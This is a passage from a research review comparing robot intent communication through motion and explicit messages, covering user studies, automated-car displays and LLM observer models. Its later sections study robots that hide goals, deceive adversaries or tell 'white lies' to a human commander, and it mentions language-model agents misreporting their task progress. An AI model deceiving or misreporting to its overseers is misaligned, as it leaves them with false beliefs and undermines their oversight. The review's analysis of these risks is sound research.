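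- **Body movement:** it leaned or moved its arm toward a turn, stretched forward before advancing, or bowed, crouched or sat to give way.
- **Lights:** a display showed that it was yielding or which way it would turn.
- **Text or speech:** it displayed or spoke a phrase such as "turning left".

Some videos combined signals that agreed or conflicted, and some had no signal. Each participant watched ten of the 78 videos. After each one, they chose the robot's next action from six options and rated their confidence and their trust in the robot from 1 to 7.

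| Signal | Correct predictions | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 4.7 |
| Body movement | 44% | 4.2 |
| Lights | 58% | |
| Speech | 82% | Above 5.5 |
| Text | 88% | Above 5.5 |

Every signal significantly improved accuracy. Without a signal, people were about as accurate as chance among the six options, but they were moderately confident in their answers. Body movement tripled their accuracy but made them significantly less confident. A partner's stated confidence is therefore a poor measure of whether they have understood the robot.

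Adding a matching signal to an explicit one didn't improve accuracy further. Conflicting signals lowered confidence compared with matching ones, especially when body movement contradicted an explicit signal, but not below the level for no signal. Trust was highest for text and speech, at just over 5, and lowest for no signal, at 4.5, but these differences were not significant.

The task itself partly explains the advantage of text, because someone who reads "turning left" and then picks "Turn Left" from a list only has to match two phrases. The display was also enlarged in the videos, and the researchers acknowledge that online clips may make explicit signals look more effective than they would be on a street.

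The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate actions from messages. Cohen and colleagues call the body movements implicit, but a bow doesn't help the robot cross the road. If communication is explicit when the robot sends a separate message, a bow counts as explicit, while a lean into a turn could be either. The condition without signals is closest to purely implicit communication, but the researchers hadn't adjusted the robot's path to make it legible, so the 14% doesn't show how well a planner like Dragan and Srinivasa's would have done.

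### The same signals on a screen and in a museum

Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, checked how much an online test exaggerates. They compared two ways of signaling on a wheeled robot. One used only a strip of colored lights, and the other used NAO, a small humanoid mounted on the robot's base, which spoke, gestured and turned its head. The robot tried to convey that it was idle, was seeking attention, was about to turn, had an error, or was stuck behind an obstacle.

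The researchers analyzed answers from 97 people who watched videos and from 139 visitors to the Deutsches Museum in Munich who saw the robot in person. After each message, people chose its meaning from a list and rated how easy it was to understand.

| | Share of correct answers | Ease of understanding, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Online | 65% | 3.33 |
| Museum | 35% | 2.95 |
| Lights | 42% | 2.70 |
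| Speech, gestures and gaze | 55% | 3.55 |

Accuracy fell by almost half in the museum, with the largest drop for the lights. Visitors watched in groups of up to 30, and noise, distractions and awkward viewing angles probably explain some of the drop. The online participants were also different people and could replay the clips, so the robot's physical presence may not account for the whole difference. Even so, the drop is a good reason to treat the 88% accuracy for text on video with caution.

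For individual messages, the humanoid did better than the lights:

- **Wanting attention:** 85% understood the humanoid and 39% the lights.
- **About to turn:** 77% and 33%.
- **Error:** 91% and 77%.

The lights for turning imitated a car's indicator, which evidently doesn't work well on an indoor robot. People only had to recognize that the robot was about to turn, not which way. Schreiter and colleagues conclude that lights are equally effective for simple states such as errors. Their figures don't quite support this, since lights scored significantly lower for errors (77% against 91%), though still far higher than they did for turns.

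The results were different for the obstacle message. When the lights flashed red, 77% of people said the robot was reporting an error, compared with 54% when the humanoid pointed at the obstacle and asked someone to clear it, and 28% when it used no speech. Many of the others thought it was asking for attention. The researchers counted this as a mistake, but a robot that asks for help is asking for attention, and a visitor who gave that answer might still have moved the obstacle.

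The study shows that two explicit messages about the same thing can produce results more than 40 percentage points apart. The result of an experiment that compares explicit messages with motion may therefore depend mostly on which message the researchers chose. The study doesn't make that comparison itself, because both versions used explicit messages and an operator controlled the robot.

### A vibration added to informative motion

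Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018), in *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication*, studied a person and a small wheeled robot crossing a room on paths that meet at a right angle, where one has to let the other go first. The robot can show its intention by slowing down or by keeping its speed. It can also signal through a vibrating device that the person wears, with three short pulses for "you go first" and one long pulse for "I go first".

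The planner uses a model learned from recorded walks to predict how the person will walk, and it also predicts how each robot movement or signal will change her belief about who has priority. It then chooses the movement and the signal together, with a penalty for signaling. In simulation, it therefore signaled only in a band of starting positions where it was unclear who would reach the crossing point first.

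Twelve people each did 20 crossings with each of three versions of the robot, and the first ten with each version were practice. One version communicated through motion and vibration, another used only motion, and the third avoided collisions without predicting what the person would do. The robot gave more weight to the person's progress in half the trials, which inclined it to yield, and more weight to its own in the rest. Participants didn't know which kind of trial they were in, and they had arithmetic questions to remember as they crossed.

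| | Motion and vibration | Motion only | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person went first when the robot meant to yield | 94% | 72% | 33% |
| Person went first when the robot didn't mean to yield | 11% | 50% | 55% |
| Path length when the robot meant to yield | 6.42 m | 6.62 m | 6.79 m |
| Path length when it didn't | 6.64 m | 6.68 m | 6.91 m |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 6.58 | 4.58 | 3.33 |

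Motion alone worked fairly well for yielding. The planner had the robot slow down early because it predicted that the person would then go ahead, while the simpler robot braked only when it was already close. Motion alone did little to show that the robot intended to go first. A robot that doesn't slow down might be claiming priority, or it might not have started braking yet, and people went first half the time. Adding the vibration made a significant difference in this case. For yielding, Che and colleagues report that motion with vibration significantly improved on collision avoidance but not on motion alone.

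The motion-only results also varied a lot from person to person. Bold participants walked ahead, saw the robot slow down and learned what that meant. Timid ones hung back, and the robot, which reacts to what people do, sometimes drove on without waiting. They never saw the movement that would have taught them it would yield. Any robot that informs people through its actions has this problem, because what people see depends partly on what they do first.

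Averaged over the two kinds of trial, adding vibration shortened walking paths by only about 2% compared with motion alone, but trust rose by two points on a seven-point scale. The trust score came from a single question to 12 people, who had learned the signals beforehand and passed a test on them. A stranger who met this robot in a corridor would have to rely on its motion alone. The study didn't test vibration with ordinary motion, so it can't show how much the informative motion still contributed once people had the vibration signal.

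### Gaze that reveals a misunderstanding

The experiments described so far added explicit messages to implicit cues. *Effects of Nonverbal Communication on Efficiency and Robustness in Human-Robot Teamwork* (Breazeal, Kidd and colleagues, 2005) instead added implicit cues to explicit ones. People used speech and pointing to teach Leonardo, an expressive humanoid robot, the names of three colored buttons and then to have it switch them all on. The robot never spoke, so the experiment compares two kinds of nonverbal communication.

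In one group, the robot nodded or shook its head when someone asked it a question, and otherwise looked straight ahead until it was about to press or point to a button. In the other group, it also followed the person with its eyes, looked where they pointed, and shrugged when it hadn't understood. The robot's speech and gesture recognition sometimes failed without being made to, so there were many misunderstandings to notice.

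The researchers analyzed videos of 18 people, nine in each group.

| | Explicit cues only | With gaze and unprompted expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 175 seconds | 101 seconds |
| Average number of errors | 6 | 3 |
| Time with no more than one error | 82 seconds | 64 seconds |
| Time with two to four errors | 184 seconds | 119 seconds |
| Time with more than four errors | 401 seconds | 118 seconds |

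The extra cues helped most when there were many errors. If someone pointed at the blue button to name it but saw the robot still looking at the red one, she could quickly name the red one instead. Without the gaze cue, she discovered the mistake only later, when she asked for the blue button and the robot pressed the wrong one or did nothing. By then, the cause was harder to identify.

False cues delayed the discovery of errors. In one session, the robot accidentally nodded after a person named a button. She took the nod as confirmation and needed longer than usual to discover that the robot hadn't learned the name.

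People in the group with the extra cues also said they understood the robot better, though the difference was significant only on a one-sided test. They didn't rate the interaction as more effective. Breazeal and colleagues report no significance tests for times and errors, and with nine people per group, a few sessions with bad speech recognition could have a large effect on the averages. The experiment also changed several things at once. A shrug serves only to communicate, so part of the benefit may come from a better explicit message rather than from gaze.

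Later work supports the idea that nonverbal cues help more when a task is difficult. In *Robot nonverbal behavior improves task performance in difficult collaborations*, Admoni, Weng and colleagues (2016) made a shared task harder by giving people more steps to memorize or by interrupting them. A robot's nonverbal behavior improved recall and shortened completion times in the harder versions but made little difference in the easy one. Many experiments in this field use tasks simple enough to explain in a minute, so they may underestimate how much such cues help.

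### Cars that brake and cars that signal

The largest body of evidence on actions and messages together comes from studies of automated cars. Pedestrians use a car's speed and distance to judge whether it will stop. At low speeds, they also look for a nod or a wave from the driver, but an automated car may have nobody to give one. Several groups have therefore fitted cars with external displays, often a band of light that pulses when the car is yielding.

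Dey, Matviienko and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating the intention of an automated vehicle to pedestrians*, set such a display against different ways of driving. Lau, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *From Visions to Reality*, describe the set-up. The car either kept going or stopped 5 meters from the pedestrian in one of three ways:

- **Early:** it braked hard from 45 meters away, then crept forward.
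- **Gentle:** it braked steadily over 40 meters.
- **Aggressive:** it braked hard from only 24 meters away.

The car's light band was either off, lit steadily to show that the car was driving itself, or moving to show that it would yield. Pedestrians indicated how willing they were to cross but didn't step into the road. The yielding signal helped most when the car was slow enough not to be an obvious threat but fast enough to leave some doubt that it would stop. When the light signaled that the car would yield but the car's movement contradicted it, pedestrians relied on the movement.

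Lau and colleagues tested the combination of light signal and braking again, using a real car and letting people cross. A person drove the car, but participants were told it was automated. They started to cross earlier when the light signaled yielding than when it was steady or off, and they rated the car as safer and more trustworthy. The signal worked better with early braking than with late braking. This supports Dey and colleagues' finding that the two channels are most effective when they match, which had been based on people's stated willingness to cross rather than actual crossings.

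The effect on timing is less consistent across studies. *Automated vehicles in urban traffic*, a virtual-reality experiment, also found that an explicit signal clearly shortened the time before people started to cross, while the distance at which the car began to brake had mixed effects. However, Lau and colleagues cite a real-car study by Faas and colleagues that found no significant differences, and a simulator study in which people crossed sooner only after someone had explained the display. They also describe an experiment by Fuest and colleagues in which people preferred early braking but took longer to recognize what it meant. A planner that rewards only early recognition might therefore choose the braking that pedestrians like less.

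*Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians* (2022) reports an online experiment in which 149 people watched videos of a car or a bus that sometimes signaled that it would yield but kept driving at a constant 30 kilometers per hour. They felt safer with this false signal than with a steady light or no light. The videos stopped when the vehicle was 11 meters, or about 1.3 seconds, from the pedestrian. Someone at a desk has less reason to check the vehicle's speed than someone at a curb, which could explain why Dey and colleagues' participants were harder to mislead. It can't be the whole explanation, because in an experiment by Kaleefathullah and colleagues, cited in the same paper, pedestrians crossed with the display on even though the car showed no sign of braking.

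People's needs also differ. In *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (2026), a study of displays and sounds for deaf and hard-of-hearing pedestrians, 24 participants said they had relied mainly on explicit signals, which for almost all of them meant the visual display. Only three said they had relied on the vehicle's motion alone. In ordinary traffic, by contrast, research has found that pedestrians rely on motion and hardly ever on explicit signals. The study's figures are self-reports, and people who have just watched a new display for an hour may overestimate its influence. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) cites earlier studies suggesting that a display can confuse people when the car's movement already gives them enough information.

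### The results by outcome

The table groups the main results by what the researchers measured. The first figure for Che and colleagues is the average share of trials in which the person went first or second as the robot intended.

| Outcome | Study | Without an explicit message | With one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct belief | Cohen and colleagues | 14% with ordinary motion | 58% with lights, 82% with speech, 88% with text |
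| Correct belief, judged from behavior | Che and colleagues | 61% with informative motion | 92% with vibration added |
| Speed | Lau and colleagues | Later start to crossing | Earlier start |
| Speed | Breazeal and colleagues | Not tested | 175 seconds, or 101 with gaze and unprompted expressions added |
| Task success | Nikolaidis and colleagues | 60% adapted | 79% with the statement, 100% with commands |
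| Trust | Nikolaidis and colleagues | Reference level | Equivalent with commands, unclear with the statement |
| Trust | Che and colleagues | 4.58 out of 7 | 6.58 out of 7 |
| Trust | Cohen and colleagues | 4.5 out of 7 | Above 5 with speech or text, not significant |
| Workload | None of these | | |

Explicit messages are much better than actions at giving people correct beliefs about the system's plan. The evidence that they make people faster is weaker. Pedestrians often start sooner with a signal, but Che and colleagues' participants walked almost as far without one, and in Unhelkar and colleagues' kitchen, planned messages raised the team's reward without significantly shortening the task. One study found a large gain in trust from explicit messages, one found none, and one found that the effect depended on the sentence used.

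Workload is the most obvious gap, since the usual argument for implicit communication is that it takes less attention. Schreiter and colleagues asked a related question, how easy each message was to understand, but both of their robots used messages. The in-car assistant that reported its steps lowered people's task load. However, that study had no informative actions to compare with the reports, because a voice assistant that works silently gives its user nothing to watch.

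The figures in different rows can't be compared, mainly because the messages differed so much in content. HERB's command was an instruction, its statement contained almost no information, Spot's text gave the answer to the question, and the vibration settled who would go first. The actions differed just as much. HERB physically blocked its partner's choice, so the partner had to give way to get the table moving, while a pedestrian who misread a car's braking could wait.

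All of these messages also concerned what the robot was about to do, what it wanted the person to do, or what state it was in. A person can often work this out by watching a little longer, which favors actions. None of the experiments included a fact like whether the water has already been salted, which nobody can discover by watching what the robot does afterwards. To test the choice the Toulouse planners make, researchers would have to let one group learn such a fact by seeing the action and tell the same fact to another group. They would then ask both groups what they believe and count how often they salt the water again.

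## Wrong beliefs, lost trust and deception

A planner that informs someone through actions or messages relies on predicting what she will believe afterwards. If the prediction is wrong, she may miss the signal or end up more confused than if the robot had simply done its task. A planner that predicts her beliefs well can also use the prediction to mislead her.

### How people misread actions

People infer more than goals when they watch an agent. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people watched agents learn two tasks, and their inferences fell into four themes: the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned. An observer model that only lists possible goals covers just the first theme. The wider range of inferences may explain why people thought a Fetch robot was confused when it turned to reset its navigation. The turn served no goal in the task, so they found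 another explanation.

People may also expect a robot to be efficient when it has a limit they don't know about. *Expressing Robot Incapability* (2018) compared simply repeating a failed attempt with motions designed to show what the robot can't do. The researchers also offered participants wrong explanations, such as a flat battery or crashed software, to test whether they had understood the cause.

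A robot can also signal the wrong part of its plan. When a person and a robot meet head-on in a hallway, the person can usually tell that the robot is going to the other end, but needs to know which side it will pass on. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026), 45 people walked back and forth past a robot that used its motion to signal either its destination or its passing side. People moved more smoothly when it signaled the side, especially if it kept updating its choice. They also found this robot more competent and less demanding.

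A distracted pedestrian may miss the signal altogether. Goyal and colleagues represent inattention with a number $\lambda$, which flattens the observer's beliefs:

$$P(g \mid \text{motion}) \propto \exp\big(-C(\text{motion}, g)/\lambda\big)$$

Suppose the robot's motion fits passing on the left better than passing on the right by 2 units of cost. A pedestrian with $\lambda = 1$ is 88% sure the robot is going left, but one with $\lambda = 10$ is only 55% sure. In a second study, also with 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly, though their ratings didn't consistently reflect this. So people may respond to a cue without thinking any better of the robot.

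A robot's track record also affects how people interpret its movements. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise an arm that put colored shapes into matching holes. Participants could push the arm toward the right hole whenever they thought it was about to make a mistake. Without corrections, the arm would have succeeded in either 25% or 75% of its 64 trials.

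| | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that people failed to correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Correct moves that people interrupted | 2.0% | 9.8% |

The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would trust the good robot and leave it alone. They suggest that people held the good robot to a higher standard and gave the poor one the benefit of the doubt. Legible motion didn't significantly improve people's judgments of when to step in, but the study had only ten people in each combination of conditions and could have missed an effect. Wang and colleagues recommend that highly competent robots avoid deviating from the best behavior. Legible motion often requires such deviations, so a good robot that exaggerates its path may lead people to interrupt it.

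### A detour that looks like a fault

A robot can become harder to understand by trying to be clear, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a robot is heading for the left of two doors, and its planner assumes that the person watching thinks both doors are equally likely. The robot can start straight ahead, bend slightly left or swing wide to the left, or make the mirror-image moves to the right. Going straight adds no cost for either door. The slight left bend adds a cost of 0.5 if the goal is the left door and 2 if it is the right door. The wide left swing adds 3 and 6, respectively. With $\beta = 1$, the noisy-rational model gives the probabilities in the first two columns.

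The person also thinks there is a 10% chance that the robot is faulty, a possibility the planner has left out. She expects a faulty robot to be equally likely to make any of the five moves.

| First move | Probability if the goal is left | If the goal is right | If faulty | Belief in left, as the planner predicts | Her actual belief in left | Her belief in a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 56% | 56% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
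| Slight bend left | 34% | 8% | 20% | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Wide swing left | 2.8% | 0.1% | 20% | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.60 |

The planner wrongly rates the wide swing as its clearest signal because a robot heading for the right door would almost never move that way. But a robot heading for the left door would rarely move that way either, so the person concludes that the robot is probably faulty. Dragan and Srinivasa's cap on exaggeration limits this kind of error without modeling its cause.

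A message doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the robot also announces "left door". She thinks it would say this with probability 0.4 if the left door is its goal, 0.1 if the other door is, and 0.25 if it is faulty. After the wide swing and the message, she understands what the robot said but is evenly split between thinking its goal is the left door and thinking it is faulty.

### Learning the observer model

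Designers could add "faulty" to the list of possibilities, but they would still need to know how likely people think a fault is. *SLOT-V* (2022) instead uses supervised learning to train a model to score how legible a robot arm's movements are. It argues that hand-written observer models may be too simple for complex environments. Learning from people can also capture their mental limits. Chakraborti and colleagues found that almost all the planners they reviewed ignored these limits.

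A language model might predict how people would judge a robot's behavior without new data from people. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, asked GPT-4 whether a human observer would find a robot's behavior explicable, legible, predictable or deliberately obscure. On 20 written situations, its answers were statistically similar to those of 100 people. The researchers then added a sentence to each situation stating that the observer couldn't see the robot, which made "can't say" the right answer. GPT-4 gave that answer in only one of the 20 cases. When 20 people watched a blurred video of a real robot, 75% chose "can't say".

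That test used a 2023 model, so it isn't a guide to what current models can do, but it does show why similar answers on ordinary cases aren't enough. The model may have been recognizing typical examples of legible behavior without working out what this observer could know. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) gives the language model the narrower job of predicting what a person would do under each possible goal. The system then compares these predictions with her actions and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Here the robot is inferring the person's goal, but a planner could use the same method to predict what she infers about the robot.

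Recent studies give reasons for caution about simulated participants. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found signs of bias and shallow judgments that kept it from simulating them accurately, though GPT-4o is now an old model. More generally, *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) cites research in which different models produced significantly different response patterns from the same description of simulated people. Its own system uses simulated groups of 50 to pilot studies that real people will later take. This is a safer use, because the real participants' responses can still show that the simulation was wrong.

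Before using a language model as a stand-in for a human observer, a robot's designers should check it against specific findings about people. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) proposes this kind of check instead of a single judgment about whether the model seems human. For example, a good stand-in should reproduce Cohen and colleagues' result that body movements made people's predictions more accurate but less confident. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes other studies that test how hard it is to tell a model's responses from a person's. A model could pass such a test and still be wrong about which door someone expects the robot to use.

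### Hiding a goal with the same mathematics

In the observer-aware process of Miura and Zilberstein, an agent that should make its goal clear earns a higher reward the closer the observer's belief is to the truth. If the goal is one of two doors, the reward can be minus the probability the observer gives to the wrong door. To make the agent hide its goal, the designer changes only the reward, replacing it with the entropy of the observer's belief, $H(b)$, so the agent does best when the observer is most uncertain.

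In the earlier corridor, with a robot heading for door A and the same error rates for messages, the two rewards are:

| What the observer sees or hears | Belief in A | Reward for accuracy | Reward for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| One step toward A | 0.65 | −0.35 | 0.94 |
| One step toward A and the message "B" | 0.31 | −0.69 | 0.90 |
| Three steps toward A | 0.86 | −0.14 | 0.59 |
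| Three steps toward A and the message "B" | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.97 |

After one step, the false message makes the observer less uncertain, because she now leans toward B. A robot meant only to keep her uncertain would therefore stay silent. After three steps, the same message almost restores her uncertainty. Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish obfuscation, which keeps several goals plausible, from deception, which makes a wrong goal seem more likely than the true one. A deceptive robot would gain from sending the false message after the first step.

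Miura and Zilberstein used the entropy reward in 30 of their 60 random mazes. Each maze had five possible goals, and sending a message carried a penalty of up to 0.25. These tests show that the same search can plan for concealment, but not how well the concealment would work on people, because the observer was simulated and never inferred that the agent was hiding anything.

### Informing one observer and not another

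An agent may have to inform a partner while an opponent is watching, like a soccer player who signals to a teammate and feints to fool a defender. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2020), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, plan for both observers at once. If $n$ goals are possible at the start, and a plan leaves $n_X$ of them possible for the adversary and $n_C$ for the cooperative observer, its score is

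$$GD = \frac{n_X - n_C}{n - 1}$$

The score is 1 when the partner knows the goal and the adversary hasn't ruled anything out.

Sreedharan and colleagues describe a truck that must deliver two of four packages, so there are six possible pairs. Two of the packages are at factory A and two are at factory B. Both observers see the truck load two packages, but only the cooperative one can tell which factory each came from. If the truck loads both packages from A, the cooperative observer knows which pair it has, while the adversary still has six possibilities, so the score is $(6-1)/5 = 1$. If it loads one from each factory, the cooperative observer has four possible pairs and the score drops to 0.4.

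The method depends on the partner having information that the adversary lacks. If both received the same observations and started with the same beliefs, they would rule out the same goals and every plan would score zero. Kulkarni and colleagues tested two planners in three domains. One finds the highest-scoring plan within a fixed number of steps, and the other searches for any plan that meets preset limits for each observer. The first planner had the higher average score in all three domains, and a conventional planner that ignored both observers had the lowest.

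The adversary may also know how the planner works. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that she could then run the planner on each candidate goal and see which one produces the behavior she observed.

### White lies by a helpful robot

Model reconciliation can also produce lies. Normally, every correction the robot sends must agree with its own model. Without this rule, the robot can tell the person anything that makes its plan look good. Suppose a rescue robot would need to report four changes to the commander's map to justify its route. It could instead tell her, falsely, that the whole east wing has collapsed. This one statement might make the route look optimal and let her return to her other work sooner.

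Sreedharan and colleagues describe two situations in which a helpful robot might lie. In the first, the true explanation takes too long to send or understand, and a simpler false one justifies the same good plan. In the second, a false belief would lead the person to do something that the robot expects to be better for the team. Sreedharan and colleagues compare these cases with the long debate over whether doctors may prescribe placebos or withhold information from patients. They also cite user studies in which people without special training seemed open to such lies if the lies were guaranteed to benefit the team.

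A real robot can rarely give that guarantee, because its sensors may be faulty or it may have overlooked something. Sreedharan and colleagues add that people may judge a robot much more harshly for a lie that goes wrong than for an honest mistake. The false belief can also outlast the task. If the commander later has to send medics into the building, she will route them around an east wing that is safe.

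Lies also weaken the robot's true messages. In the corridor, the message "A" raised belief in door A to 0.80 because the listener thought it four times as likely to be true as false. If she learns that the robot sometimes lies for her own good, she might put the probability of a true message at 0.3 and of a false one at 0.2. The same message then raises her belief only to 0.60, even when the robot is honest. The robot would have to send more messages or make larger detours to inform her as well as before.

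Finding a good lie can also take more computation than finding a good true explanation. If the robot may change any of 40 facts, it has about a trillion sets of changes to consider, compared with 1,024 if it can only choose among ten true corrections. Sreedharan and colleagues remark that telling the truth may be easier, at least computationally.

A robot can save time by telling only part of the truth, so a lack of time, the usual reason given for white lies, doesn't justify saying something false. The rescue robot could tell the commander that several passages have changed and offer her the details later. That wouldn't prove to her that the route is optimal, but it would leave her with no new false beliefs. However, Sreedharan and colleagues note that a minimal explanation could count as a lie by omission if it relies on the listener's remaining false beliefs. The distinction between a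 partial explanation and a lie is easier to defend if the commander knows that the explanation is partial and can ask for the rest.

### Actions and statements as evidence

An action is hard to fake if it would be impossible, or take much more effort, in any other situation. When the commander sees a robot open a door, she knows the door wasn't locked, and when she sees it lift an awkward block, she knows it can. A message saying "the door is unlocked" takes the same effort to send whether or not it is true, so the commander has to rely on what she knows about the robot.

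Many informative actions are much easier to fake. A robot heading for door B loses only 2 by stepping toward A, so the step is worthwhile if misleading the observer gains it more than that. Inability is also easier to fake than ability, because a strong robot can pretend to struggle with a block but a weak one can't lift it. An action is evidence only to someone who sees it, so if the robot salts the water while its partner is away, she can rely only on what it tells her.

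A false signal about a robot's destination tends to stop misleading observers as the robot nears its true goal. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a radius around that goal within which an observer with a clear view will see it as the most likely destination. A false statement about the past, however, may mislead someone indefinitely. For example, a cook who wrongly believes that the robot has salted the water could watch the robot all evening without finding out.

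Well-worded statements can persuade people more than the evidence justifies, particularly when they can't check the statements. Participants in Verma and colleagues' study generally agreed with GPT-4's reasons for its answers, with average ratings between 3.5 and 4.2 out of 5 for the four kinds of behavior. They rated its answers to the ordinary situations, where it did well, and nothing in those answers would have warned them that it would fail once the observer's view was blocked. Repetition can have a similar effect. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, two matching explicit signals, such as text and speech, produced the highest confidence, about 6.1 out of 7, but didn't improve accuracy. Both signals came from the same robot, so the second added little evidence. People can also trust a robot too little, like the participants who suspected that the table-carrying robot only thought it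 knew best.

A language-model agent's reports can differ from its actions. In the customer-service tests described earlier, some models often reported that work on a half-finished task had not started. An inaccurate report takes the same effort to write as an accurate one, so a record of the agent's actions is better evidence.
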